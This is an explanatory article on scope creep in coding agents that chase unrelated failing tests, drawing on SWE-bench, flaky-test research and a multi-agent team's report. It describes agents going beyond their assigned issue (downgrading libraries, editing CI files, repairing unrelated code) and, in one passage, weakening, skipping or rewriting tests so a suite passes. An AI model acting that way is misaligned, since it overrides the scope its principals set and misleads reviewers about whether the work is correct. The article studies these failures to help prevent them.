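# Scope creep in coding agents that try to fix unrelated test failures

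## Coding agents, failing tests and the limits of a task

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a software project over many steps, with little or no human input. Suppose a developer gives one a bug report saying that the project's date parser reads 03/04/2021 as 4 March even when the user has chosen day-first order. Before changing anything, the agent runs the project's tests, and nine fail. None of the nine involves dates. Four crash inside a plotting library, two try to download a file, two check how the program rounds money, and one times a background job. If the agent's instructions are to keep working until the tests pass, it may try to fix all nine. The date parser may then be a small part of what the agent changes, or the agent may never get back to it. This drift is usually called scope creep, in software as in other kinds of project work.

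The bug report in this example is an issue, GitHub's term for a ticket that tracks a bug, a wanted feature or some other goal. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, in a repository that also stores the code's history. Most repositories include a test suite, a set of short programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A programmer proposes a fix as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds the project and runs checks on each proposed change. The checks usually include the tests and often much else, such as code style rules.

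A coding agent needs tools to do its work. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024), a paper on combining several agents, lists the usual ones: functions for moving around the code, finding relevant passages, editing files and running tests. The model works through a series of calls, each of which takes in some or all of the output from earlier calls. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, permissions and stopping conditions.

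Researchers define "agent" differently. Agentless, a system that takes a language model through a fixed sequence of steps, counts as an agent under the definition in *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* but not under the one in *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), which requires the model to have some autonomy and to act through commands or other tools. The narrower definition is more useful here because a system that cannot choose its next step has little chance to go beyond its task.

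Programmers used tests to guide their work long before coding agents existed, and the best-known method is test-driven development. It has three steps, called Red, Green and Refactor. For the date bug, the programmer first writes a test that feeds in 03/04/2021 with day-first order and expects 3 April. The test fails (Red). She then changes the parser just enough to make it pass (Green), and afterwards tidies the code while checking that the tests still pass (Refactor). In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) stress that the first failure has to be relevant. They treat a test that does not compile, a test that fails because of its environment and a test that exposes the reported defect as different outcomes.

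That cycle does not require the programmer to fix every failing test in the project. Many agent set-ups borrow only the steps of running the tests, editing the code and running the tests again. A loop that repeats these steps until no test fails no longer limits the agent to tests that are relevant to its task.

### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from a benchmark called SWE-bench, and the way it was built explains why unrelated failures are such a nuisance there. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 93,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python repositories, including Django and matplotlib. They kept the about 11,400 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

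They then split each pull request into a test patch, which contained the edits to test files, and a reference patch (also called the gold patch), which contained everything else and was the developers' own fix. For each candidate task, they installed the project as it stood before the fix, applied the test patch, and ran the tests in the files it touched. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the same tests again. They gave each test one of four labels by comparing its results in the two runs.

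| Label | Before the reference patch | After it | Part in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | fails | passes | must pass, as evidence that the patch fixes the issue |
| Pass-to-pass | passes | passes | must still pass, as evidence that nothing else broke |
| Fail-to-fail | fails | fails | none |
| Pass-to-fail | passes | fails | none |

Jimenez and colleagues discarded every task that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task sits in a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and its reference patch changes about 15 lines, usually in a single function. It has one fail-to-pass test to check that the issue is fixed and 51 pass-to-pass tests to check that existing behavior still works.

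The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the test patch. Most of the tests that will decide its score are therefore either missing from its copy of the project or present only in an older form. An existing test may fail because of the reported bug, but fixing the failing tests that an agent finds on its first run generally does not improve its score, because they are either fail-to-fail tests or in files that the benchmark never ran.

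In 2024 OpenAI, working with the benchmark's creators, released a smaller set of 500 tasks called SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed because at least one reviewer found a serious fault. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, cites a later warning from OpenAI that the tasks were increasingly exposed to contamination, meaning that models may have been trained on them.

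"Verified" has a narrow meaning here. The developers judged whether the issue was clear and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They could flag other major problems in a free-text field, but neither of the two set questions was about the rest of the test suite. An agent working on a Verified task can therefore still encounter many unrelated test failures.

Most of the fixes are small. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that annotators estimated 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and that these fixes change five lines on average. Another 52% of tasks fall between 15 minutes and an hour, with an average of 14 lines changed. If an agent added nine extra repairs to a five-line fix, the repairs would make up most of the patch.

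### Why tests fail before anyone has touched the code

A pre-existing failure is a test that fails before the agent changes anything. The nine failures in the date example cover four of the common causes.

The four crashes in the plotting library occurred because the project's code was written for an older release, and the newer one installed on the agent's machine no longer has a function that the tests call. Changed dependencies are a particular hazard on SWE-bench because its tasks are old. Brand and Denain found that half the issues in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier, and some go back as far as 12 years. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes running a team of agents on the benchmark and reports that the code in several tasks ran correctly only with an older version of Python or of particular libraries.

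The two download tests fail because there is no network connection. Agents often work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that may have no internet access, and editing the project's code won't restore the connection.

The timing test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It expects a background job to finish within a second, so it fails when the machine is busy. Flaky tests can mislead an agent, which may edit something, re-run the test, see it pass and conclude that the edit fixed it.

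The remaining two tests involve money. The program rounds 2.675 to 2.67, but the tests correctly expect 2.68. This is a real bug that nobody has fixed yet. These two failures are the most tempting of the nine to fix, because doing so would clearly improve the software.

CI can also fail for reasons unrelated to a project's code. In December 2024 GitHub (2024) announced that it was retiring old versions of actions/cache, a component that stores files between CI runs, and that any workflow calling them after 1 March 2025 would fail. It also scheduled "brownouts" on three days in February, hours when such builds would fail on purpose as a warning. A pull request could fail at half past five on 4 February and pass an hour later with no change to its code. By January GitHub (2025) had also set brownout dates for the Ubuntu 20 image, an operating system on which many projects ran their checks.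 Benkovich and Valkov's agents ran into the actions/cache retirement on SWE-bench repositories. This is a failed check rather than a failed test, but the agent sees the same red mark and can't clear it by changing a date parser.

Sometimes a test fails because of a problem in the test suite itself. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an application whose tests all shared one set of fixture data, the made-up users and connections that tests run against. Agents had added to it piece by piece, and nobody had designed the whole. One test then failed on every run, for a reason unrelated to the change under review. The immediate problem was easy to fix by giving the failing scenario separate data and cleaning up leftover records. Meiklejohn distinguishes this from flakiness because the failure was consistent. Re-running the test would not have exposed the failure as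 noise, and an agent could easily have assumed that its own edit had caused it.

Even the people who run benchmarks struggle to get a clean environment. OpenAI listed unreliable set-up as one of the three main problems with the original SWE-bench, because it made tests fail whatever the agent did. In response, OpenAI helped build a new evaluation harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports the research institute's own runs on 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure.

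### What counts as scope creep

For a coding agent, scope creep means making changes or doing work that the assigned issue neither asks for nor needs. The date issue asks only for correct day-first dates, but fixing it may require other work, which would not be scope creep.

Suppose the parser's file begins by importing a function that a newer version of some library has removed. Python stops at that line, so the parser cannot run and nobody can check a fix to it. Repairing the import is therefore part of the job, even though the issue never mentions it. A rough way to sort such cases is to leave the extra change out and see whether the date fix still works and anyone can still check it. If so, the issue did not need the change. By this standard, the import repair is part of the task, but the rounding bug is not. Neither are the plotting crashes, unless they stop the test run before it reaches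 the date tests.

A test's name is a poor guide to whether its failure is related to the issue. If one of the nine had been a calendar export test that failed because the export code calls the date parser, it would have been evidence about the bug in the issue. An agent therefore has to investigate failures that seem unrelated for long enough to tell whether they are, and doing so is not scope creep. It can reasonably spend a few steps reading an error message and tracing it to a missing network connection, but rewriting the download code would go beyond the task.

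Changes that the agent needs to do its work do not always belong in the pull request, either. If the code runs only with an older plotting library, the agent can install that version in its sandbox and leave the project's list of dependencies alone. An agent can also exceed its task without the patch showing it. It might spend most of its effort on the two download tests, give up, and submit a five-line fix to the parser that looks faultless to a reviewer.

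Whether an extra change counts as scope creep sometimes depends on the project's customs. Benkovich and Valkov note that developers commonly improve test coverage, clear up style warnings or refactor related code as part of a fix. A new test that reproduces the date bug would be normal, since every pull request behind SWE-bench changed test files. A general clean-up of the parser is harder to judge, and the project's usual practice is probably a better guide than any definition. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately allow for solutions that differ from the reference patch, and a longer patch may just be another way to fix the same bug, so length is only a hint of scope creep.

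Scope creep is easy to confuse with a regression, which *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) defines as the breaking of a test that previously passed. The rounding tests were already failing before the agent made any edits, so their failures are not regressions. The agent would cause a regression without scope creep if its one-line change to the parser broke the calendar export, whereas repairing the rounding without breaking anything would be scope creep alone. The two can also occur together, since every additional file an agent edits is another place to break something. Telling old failures from new ones requires a baseline run of the tests before any edit, to record which of them already fail.

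Altering tests just to make them pass is a different fault. The agent could delete the rounding tests, mark them to be skipped, or change the expected value from 2.68 to 2.67. The suite would then pass, but customers would still get the wrong amount. This would also be scope creep, because the rounding tests have nothing to do with dates, but an agent can commit the same fault within its task by weakening a date test until the broken parser passes it. However, when an issue changes what the program is supposed to do, a correct fix has to update the tests that check for the old behaviour.

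## Why a strict test loop can pull an agent away from its issue

An agent that sets out to fix a date parser and ends up repairing the rounding code may be following its instructions exactly. "Keep working until the tests pass" amounts to a short procedure:

1. Run the tests and record which ones fail.
2. Edit the code, the tests or the environment.
3. Run the tests again and record which ones fail now.
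4. If the stopping rule holds, submit the patch. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The trouble comes from step 4. Let B be the tests that failed in the baseline run, C the tests that fail now, and T the tests that express the issue. A test belongs in T if it fails because of the reported bug and should pass once the bug is gone. The stopping rule could take either of these forms:

- Strict rule: stop when C is empty.
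- Issue-scoped rule: stop when no test in T fails and C contains nothing outside B and T.

Under the issue-scoped rule, the agent may leave a test failing only if it was already failing and does not concern the issue (C ⊆ B \ T). The strict rule doesn't depend on which tests were already failing or which ones concern the issue, so it would be the same for any issue in the project.

Suppose the agent has written a perfect fix for the dates. Every test in T passes and nothing else has broken, but the nine unrelated tests still fail. Under the strict rule, the agent can't stop yet. Anything it does to make those nine pass is outside the issue, whether it repairs other code, changes a library or weakens a test. Otherwise it must disobey the instruction or run out of time. So if B contains even one lasting failure unrelated to the issue, an agent that obeys the strict rule must exceed its task,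 however good its fix is.

This reasoning about a rule does not show how often agents behave this way. A capable model might call the nine failures unrelated and stop, although Benkovich and Valkov did report this kind of drift on SWE-bench.

### Why SWE-bench makes the strict rule worse

A SWE-bench agent does not receive the developers' test patch, so its copy of the project may contain none of the tests in T, and every failure in its first run may be unrelated to the issue. In that case, the strict loop has the agent work on nine unrelated failures instead of the issue.

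If no test fails at the start, the strict rule holds before the agent has edited anything. The issue-scoped rule has the same flaw when T is empty, since C then equals B. Neither rule is much use until the agent has written a reproduction test, one that fails while the reported bug is present, and has seen it fail for the right reason. Writing this test and seeing it fail is the Red step of test-driven development.

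One of the benchmark's filters probably removed some unrelated failures by accident. Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidate tasks whose tests, before the fix, raised Python's ImportError or AttributeError, which usually mean that a module or function is missing. They wanted to exclude tests that relied on names only the developers could have known, but an incompatible library can cause the same errors. But the filter covered only the test files the developers had edited, in environments the researchers had built by hand for each release. An agent that runs the whole suite or builds its own environment can still run into these errors.

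### A worked example

In a hypothetical project with 1,000 tests, nine fail at baseline. Six fail because of a newer version of a numerical library, two need a network connection, and one exposes a real rounding bug. The agent adds a test that reproduces the date issue, then fixes the parser. If it goes on to work on the baseline failures, it installs an older version of the library, which clears six failures but breaks four tests that used to pass.

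| After the agent... | Old failures | Reproduction test | New failures | Total failing | Strict rule | Issue-scoped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs the baseline | 9 | not yet written | 0 | 9 | continue | write a test first |
| adds the reproduction test | 9 | fails | 0 | 10 | continue | continue |
| fixes the date parser | 9 | passes | 0 | 9 | continue | stop |
| downgrades the library | 3 | passes | 4 | 7 | continue | continue |

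An agent under the issue-scoped rule submits its patch at the third row. Under the strict rule it continues to the fourth, where the number of failing tests has fallen from nine to seven. An agent that tracks only this total will treat the change as progress, even though it broke four tests that had been passing. It may then rewrite the code behind those four to suit the older library, adding more files to the patch. Some tests would still fail, because two of them need a network. The agent can only skip those two or replace the download with a canned response.

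If the agent had downgraded the library before fixing the parser, the issue-scoped rule would have required it to deal with the four new failures before stopping. Undoing the downgrade would probably have been the easiest way to do that.

The downgrade would gain nothing on SWE-bench even if it cleared every failure. In the original evaluation procedure, the evaluator installs the project before applying the agent's patch. A change to the project's dependency list therefore comes too late to affect which libraries are present, and any code the agent rewrote for the older library has to run with whatever version the evaluator installed.

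The four broken tests also show why the issue-scoped rule has to cover more than T. An agent that checked only its reproduction test would still submit the patch after the downgrade. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests that agents commonly fail by causing such damage. In its runs of ten models on 280 chains of requests, the most common first failure for every model was to carry out the request but break something else. This accounted for 37–55% of first failures, depending on the model, although language models assigned the causes and the paper treats the labels as indicative. In 1,251 of the 1,329 places where existing behaviour broke, a previously passing test failed. Comparing C with B would expose that kind of damage if the agent has the test and runs it.

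Breaking earlier behaviour can account for a large share of agents' failures and still occur in a small share of their attempts. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which agents extend a feature in several stages, agents broke earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked.

### What flaky tests do to both rules

Suppose a suite has 20 flaky tests, each of which fails independently in 5% of runs. The chance that all 20 pass in a given run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even with a perfect fix and no other failures, an agent would see at least one failing test in nearly two runs out of three, and would need about 2.8 runs on average to get a clean one. If it edits something between runs, the next run has a 36% chance of being clean even if the edit did nothing.

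The issue-scoped rule barely helps here, because a flaky test that passed in the baseline run but fails now looks like a new failure. Each of the 20 tests has a 4.75% chance of doing this (0.95 × 0.05), so the chance of no false alarm is about 38%. Re-running the apparent new failures once before acting on them helps much more. A test that fails one time in 20 fails twice in a row only one time in 400, which raises the chance of no false alarm to about 95%.

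Real flaky tests are often not independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects, each of which had run its test suite 10,000 times. It found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, averaging 13.5 tests per cluster. The main causes were network problems and unstable external dependencies. If the 20 tests in the calculation always failed together, 95% of runs would be clean, but the other 5% would show 20 failures at once. An agent that had just made an edit could easily mistake them all for effects of that edit.

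A changed test result can be weak evidence about the latest edit. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports that Leong and colleagues found flakiness caused more than 80% of the changes in test results they studied at Google. The figure may well be much lower for smaller projects.

### How early detours affect later steps

A language model chooses each action from the text in its context, which holds the issue, its instructions and a record of earlier steps, up to a length limit. The average SWE-bench issue is only 195 words. If an agent starts with the plotting crashes, it adds error messages, source files and installation logs to its context, and the date issue may soon be a tiny part of it. Another step on plotting is then a natural continuation, because the recent text is all about plotting.

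Jimenez and colleagues found some evidence that irrelevant text makes models worse at resolving tasks. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of tasks when given up to 13,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of retrieved code, but 1.22% with up to 50,000, even though the larger selections included more of the files that needed editing. When it was given the right files with most of the code that wasn't near the developers' edits removed, its score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%. The differences are small and the scores very low, and the drop from 1.96% to 1.22% is only about 17 tasks. The models also wrote their patches without running any tests. Current agents handle much longer contexts, so the result supports the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

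Some harnesses try to keep the context small. Benkovich and Valkov's harness replaces older history with a summary of the main decisions and the state of the plan, and it sends any command output above 50,000 tokens to a file. But a summary can also keep the agent on work unrelated to its issue. If the agent is working on the plotting tests when the harness summarises its history, the summary may record "get the plotting tests to pass" as the current plan.

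A detour changes the agent's working environment as well as its context. After the downgrade, every later test run uses the older library, and half-finished repairs stay in the files until the agent removes them. Detours also use up steps. If an agent has a limit of 100 steps and spends 12 on each of the nine failures, it will run out before it reaches the date parser.

### When a baseline failure is evidence about the issue

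A failure can be pre-existing and still be what the agent should fix. The bug in the issue existed before the agent started, so any existing test that exposes it fails at baseline and belongs to both B and T.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, built a benchmark where fixing such failures is part of the task. The agent receives a Java project whose latest commit changed the program but not its tests, and it must update the tests. In 172 of the 314 tasks, some of the tests that need updating already fail when the agent starts. In one task, a 12-line change to jsoup, a library for reading web pages, had broken three tests. The agent, Codex CLI, first ran the test file that looked most relevant and found one of them. It found the other two, in a different package, only when it ran the full suite. If it had dismissed failures in distant files as unrelated,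 it would have missed both.

A baseline run can show that the agent did not cause a failure, but not that the failure is irrelevant to the issue. *ANTE* (2026) describes an agent that compared test runs with and without its change one step before finishing. Without the change, 13 tests failed, all with network errors from httpbin, a web service that the tests call. The comparison showed that the agent's edit had not caused these failures, and the error messages gave it a reason to ignore them. If the issue had been about how the program handles an unavailable server, the agent would have had reason to investigate the same 13 failures.

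A test whose error traces back to the date parser, like the calendar export test, probably belongs in T. This is even more likely if a trial fix to the parser makes the test pass, and it passes again when the agent reruns it. T can therefore grow as the agent learns more about the bug.

It also helps to know whether several failures share a cause. Parry and colleagues measured how closely two flaky tests were linked by comparing the runs in which they failed. If one test fails in four runs and another in six, with three runs in common, at least one of them fails in seven runs, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. A distance of zero means they always fail together. This measure works only for flaky tests, because tests that fail in every run all have a distance of zero from one another, even if one needs a network and another exposes a rounding bug.

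To find out whether steady failures share a cause, the agent has to compare error messages or remove a suspected cause and see which tests recover. The library downgrade in the worked example would be a good experiment because it would show that six failures had one cause. The agent could then undo the downgrade. A shared cause makes the strict rule less work to follow, since one repair may clear many failures. But a cause that affects many tests often lies in something that much of the project uses, so repairing it can affect a lot of other code.

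### Where the issue-scoped rule goes wrong

The issue-scoped rule is only as good as T, and on SWE-bench the agent usually has to write T itself. Suppose its reproduction test covers 03/04/2021, but the bug also affects 03-04-2021, and an old calendar export test fails for that reason. If the agent doesn't recognise that the export test is relevant, the issue-scoped rule will let it stop with only part of the bug fixed, whereas the strict rule would make it keep looking. The strict rule is also easier to enforce, since a harness can check whether any test fails without determining which tests are relevant to the issue.

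A test that already fails also cannot reveal new damage. If a download test fails because there is no network, it will still fail if the agent breaks the download code. C does not change, so the issue-scoped rule cannot detect the regression.

The opposite problem is that a correct fix can break tests. The developer's 12-line change to jsoup broke three tests that expected the old page layout. An agent making that change would see three new failures outside B and T, so the rule would not let it stop. It would have to recognise that the change had made the old expectations wrong, update the tests and count them as part of T. Otherwise it might undo a correct fix to satisfy the rule. Letting the agent make that judgement is also risky, because it could excuse a real regression in the same way.

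In 207 of Shang and colleagues' tasks, developers updated tests that still passed but didn't properly check the new behaviour. Neither stopping rule can find such outdated tests, because both rely only on failures. The benchmark includes only commits in which developers changed both the program and its tests, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary fixes need such updates.

A better stopping rule may not be enough to keep changes small. Shang and colleagues' prompt allowed agents to stop if the remaining failures were clearly unrelated or pre-existing and could not be resolved without editing the program itself. Even so, when developers had changed only one test method, agents changed about 3.6 on average. The researchers had already excluded commits with unrelated failures, so those failures cannot explain the extra edits. Agents seem somewhat prone to making too many changes even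 without a strict loop.

Choosing a baseline is harder when an agent works on several requests in a row. Wang and colleagues had agents extend features on top of their own earlier code without telling them whether the previous stage had failed. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9% contained a defect from an earlier stage. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 22.6% of stages that followed a failed one, compared with 70.2% after a successful one, though part of that gap may reflect harder features. If an agent records a new baseline before each request, a test it broke during the last request counts as a pre-existing failure, and the agent can ignore its own mistake under the issue-scoped rule. Keeping the baseline from before the agent's first edit would avoid this, as long as the agent also updates tests that later requests have made obsolete.

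## A report from a team of agents on SWE-bench

In theory, an agent that must fix every failing test has to work outside its assigned issue whenever an unrelated test keeps failing. Benkovich and Valkov describe what real agents did under a similar procedure. Both work at Agyn, which makes an open-source platform for running teams of agents. They built one such team for their own production work and later tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

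### Four agents and one pull request

The team has four members, all running on OpenAI models at a medium reasoning setting.

| Agent | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | GPT-5 | Decides which agent works next and carries information between them |
| Researcher | GPT-5 | Studies the issue and the code, then writes a specification for the fix |
| Engineer | GPT-5-Codex | Edits the code and runs the tests |
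| Reviewer | GPT-5-Codex | Reads the pull request and either approves it or asks for changes |

The agents communicate only through the manager, which calls one of them, passes it the context for its job and receives its output. The number of steps and review rounds isn't fixed. Each agent has its own sandbox and each role has its own GitHub account, so on GitHub the exchange looks like four people working on a project.

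For each task, Benkovich and Valkov made a copy of the repository on GitHub and required the agents to open a pull request there. They told the engineer to run the existing test suite first, to establish a baseline, and again after each substantive change. A task counted as complete only when the reviewer approved the pull request. If the manager wrote an ordinary reply instead of calling a "finish" tool, the harness prompted it to keep working. These measures were meant to stop agents from quitting early. The researcher's specification probably did the most to keep them from doing too much.

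The second version of the paper reports that the team resolved 361 tasks, or 72.2%. The first version, from February 2026, reported one more task, or 72.4%. The simplest system in the comparison, mini-SWE-agent, is a single agent with only a command line. It resolved 65.0% with GPT-5 and 71.8% with GPT-5.2 on a higher reasoning setting. OpenHands, a general platform for coding agents, also resolved 71.8% with GPT-5.

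The two-task lead over the other systems could easily be luck, since a score near 72% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points, but the 36-task lead over the weakest system probably isn't. The scores also don't isolate the benefit of working as a team, because the Agyn engineer used a model specialised in code and the systems differed in their tools and procedures.

### What the agents did about failures they had not caused

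Benkovich and Valkov found that testing before and after each change worked well when a project's dependencies installed cleanly and its first test run reflected how the project was meant to behave. They say these conditions did not hold for a "substantial portion" of the tasks.

They are cautious about unrelated test failures, writing that the engineer "may attempt to address unrelated failures" and widen its changes beyond the issue. They say this can draw it away from the right solution and harm the team's coordination. They are more definite about environment and CI failures. In several cases, the agents became occupied with these and never got back to the fix.

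Their example is the CI failure caused by the retired actions/cache component. The agents responded to problems like this by downgrading dependencies, reconfiguring their environments or trying to adjust the CI. Only some of these changes are scope creep. Installing an older library in a sandbox doesn't change the repository, but CI settings are usually files in the repository, so an agent that repairs them has to include those edits in a pull request about something else.

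The agents encountered the CI failure only because they worked through GitHub. When the Agyn team opened a real pull request on a copy of an old repository, GitHub tried to run the checks that the project had set up years earlier. SWE-bench itself does not run a project's CI, so an agent working in a closed container would not have seen the error.

After such failures disrupted many runs, Benkovich and Valkov told the agents to give low priority to CI checks that were clearly unrelated to the requested change. They acknowledge that this departs from normal development practice. They don't report how well the instruction worked, and they mention no similar instruction for failures in tests the engineer ran itself. The instruction also relies on the agent to judge what is clearly unrelated. That would be easy when a failure involves a retired caching component, but hard when a calendar export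 test fails because of the date parser.

The engineer was supposed to have a baseline, so in principle it could tell old failures from new ones. If it still tried to fix the old ones, recording a baseline is not enough to keep an agent working on its assigned issue. The agent also needs to know what to do with the failures in the baseline.

Sometimes the agents did extra work for other reasons. Benkovich and Valkov say that they often went beyond what the benchmark expected, for example by improving tests or tidying related code, so even working patches occasionally differed from the reference patch. They regard this as a clash between good engineering habits and a benchmark built on minimal fixes. The clash may affect scores less than they suggest, because extra edits lower the score only if they make one of the scoring tests fail. The habit also makes the team's pull requests harder to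 interpret, because wide-ranging changes don't prove that a failing test drew the engineer into unrelated work.

### How much weight the report can bear

Benkovich and Valkov don't report how often any of this happened. If "several cases" means five tasks, drift lowered the team's score by at most one percentage point, too little to detect from the score. If it means 50, drift accounts for more than a third of the 139 tasks the team failed to resolve. They also didn't run the same team without the test-first procedure, so they can't show that the procedure caused the drift. An agent without that instruction might have run the tests anyway and tried to fix the same failures.

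Some of the failures may have come from the team's own set-up. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes each SWE-bench task as coming with a container image, a ready-made environment for its repository. Benkovich and Valkov deliberately gave their agents only a shell, Git, GitHub's command-line tool and Nix, a package manager for installing whatever else they needed. They report that this worked better than a prepared environment, which often clashed with a project's requirements, but they give no figures. An agent that starts by installing the newest version of a plotting library can cause the failures it then finds in its baseline run.

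The hardware probably caused more unrelated test failures. The evaluation ran several tasks at once on one MacBook Pro, which sometimes ran out of memory. Time limits also cut off slow test suites, and agents then tried running the tests in batches or in parallel. Tests that depend on timing are likely to fail on a machine that overloaded.

These problems make the report poor evidence of how often SWE-bench itself presents agents with unrelated failures, but it is better evidence of how agents respond to such failures. An engineer that sees nine failing tests has the same decision to make wherever the failures came from. Benkovich and Valkov attribute the limitations largely to the benchmark, but the retirement of actions/cache also broke builds in actively maintained projects.

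Humans were also more involved than the description of the experiment suggests. The stated protocol rules out manual prompt edits and corrective actions during a run. Yet the authors added the instruction about CI checks after watching agents struggle, and when a run broke down, they sometimes resumed it from the work saved on GitHub and told the system to proceed. They may have added the instruction between runs, which would fit the protocol's wording, but they did so in response to the benchmark and don't say which of the 500 results came before the change. Resuming a run may also have given an agent a fresh start after a detour, in which case the final score would not reflect some of the drift.

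The models are also old now. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) used mini-SWE-agent to test nine models, some newer and some older, on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.2% of them working alone. A model that much stronger may be better at recognising irrelevant failures, though a higher score does not prove it.

### What the public pull requests could show

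Benkovich and Valkov published the copied repositories, along with the issues, pull requests and comments that the agents wrote in them. Someone could use these records to count much of what isn't counted in the paper.

| What an auditor could look for | What it might mean |
|---|---|
| Edits to CI settings or dependency lists | A repair to the environment ended up in the patch |
| Edits to existing tests for other features | The engineer was trying to clear unrelated failures |
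| Unrelated failures in the researcher's specification | The drift began before the engineer started work |
| Commits that a later commit reverses | The engineer began a detour and abandoned it |
| Review comments about unrelated failures | The detour took up the reviewer's time too |
| An approved pull request with checks still failing | The team left at least some failures alone |

None of these signs is conclusive. Some issues do need a new dependency, for instance. The auditor would have to test the fix without each suspicious change, preferably before learning whether the benchmark counted the task as resolved.

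The rate of scope creep should be calculated over only the tasks on which the engineer faced an unrelated failure. Suppose the auditor found unrelated repairs in 20 pull requests. That would be 4% of all 500 tasks, but if only 60 tasks had unrelated failures, agents would have made unrelated repairs in a third of the tasks where they had the chance. Re-running each project's tests at its starting point would give an estimate of how many tasks had such failures. The estimate would not be exact, because the engineer's sandbox no longer exists and may have produced failures of its own.

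The most serious cases would also be missing from pull requests. If the engineer spent its whole run on a broken plotting library, it may never have opened one. Many detours would have happened in a sandbox and left nothing on GitHub. The Agyn platform can record every language model call, so full records of the runs would show these detours if they were kept and released.

Finding out whether the test loop causes the drift would take a new experiment, which could adapt the design of *Switch-SWE* (2026). *Switch-SWE* gives an agent the same task twice, once without interruption and once interleaved with four other unfinished tasks from the same repository. To study scope creep, an agent could receive the same issue once in a repository where all tests pass at the start and once in a repository where nine unrelated tests fail. Running both versions with and without the instruction to test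 first would separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the loop.

### How one detour could occupy the whole team

Benkovich and Valkov say that chasing unrelated failures can harm coordination, but they don't explain how. The possible explanations below are inferences from the team's design, not something they observed.

Suppose the engineer is assigned to fix the date parser but starts fixing the plotting crashes. It installs an older plotting library, rewrites two files to work with it, and tells the manager that four other tests have begun to fail. The manager sees only what the other agents report. Unless the engineer adds that none of this concerns dates, the manager may ask the researcher to investigate the four failures and may then give the engineer the findings as a new specification. That would make the plotting work an official part of the task.

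The reviewer has its own sandbox, which may still contain the newer plotting library, so the rewritten plotting code might fail there after passing in the engineer's sandbox. The reviewer would be right to ask for changes, but the engineer would be unable to reproduce the failure. The finished date fix would have to wait, because the task cannot end until the reviewer approves the whole pull request.

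Every unrelated change gives the reviewer something else to object to. If each of nine extra repairs had an independent 10% chance of drawing an objection, the chance of at least one would be about 61%. Extra review also takes time. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) compared ways of checking a team's work on eight Python libraries. When the manager reviewed every round of work, the pass rate was 60.2%, compared with 55.1% when engineers checked their own, but the runs took about 64% longer. The extra time may be justified for finding mistakes in a fix, but not for arguing about code that nobody asked the team to change.

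A team could also cut short an engineer's work on unrelated failures. The reviewer has not spent an hour reading plotting errors, and it could tell the engineer to remove the unrelated changes. The reviewer might not do so, since it is the same model as the engineer and may have the same idea of what belongs in a good pull request. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loop Engineering* that a reviewer with the same premises and context as the agent that wrote the code may only repeat its conclusions.

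Benkovich and Valkov describe in detail one coordination failure, in which the manager sometimes waited for agents that had already finished. They fixed this by requiring each agent to signal that it was done and ready for more work, and the team then became much more reliable. The delays came from unclear messages, so they are not evidence that test failures stalled the team.

### A hierarchy that edited less than a single agent

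Xu and colleagues found that their team of agents was less prone to over-editing than an agent working alone. In their system, an orchestrator agent assigns parts of the job to sub-agents. Claude 4 proposed candidate roles for the sub-agents, an automated search tried them in different combinations on 12 issues, and Claude 4 then rated how helpful each had been. The final system used the best two.

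This hierarchy resolved 53.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.8% for a single agent using the same fairly small model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. On SWE-bench Live, a set of 300 more recent issues, the hierarchy resolved 20.0% and the single agent 12.3%. Xu and colleagues read runs in which the two systems had different outcomes. The single agent frequently wrote extremely long patches, with attempts at new tests and edits unrelated to the bug. The hierarchy's patches tended to be short and confined to one area. When a bug needed fixing in several places, the single agent often missed one of them or edited unrelated code as well.

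They give no count either. They looked only at runs where one system succeeded and the other failed, so the sample leaves out every task where the single agent over-edited but both systems still passed. They don't say whether failing tests prompted the extra edits.

The two reports can both be right, because the teams divided the work differently. In the hierarchy, sub-agents receive only the context that the orchestrator passes to them and cannot see its history. The longest model input per task was on average 12% shorter than the single agent's on Verified and 25% shorter on Live. Agyn's engineer both ran the whole test suite and edited the code, so the error messages from every unrelated failure entered the context it used to write the fix. This difference may explain why the hierarchy stayed closer to its issues, but nobody has tested that explanation.

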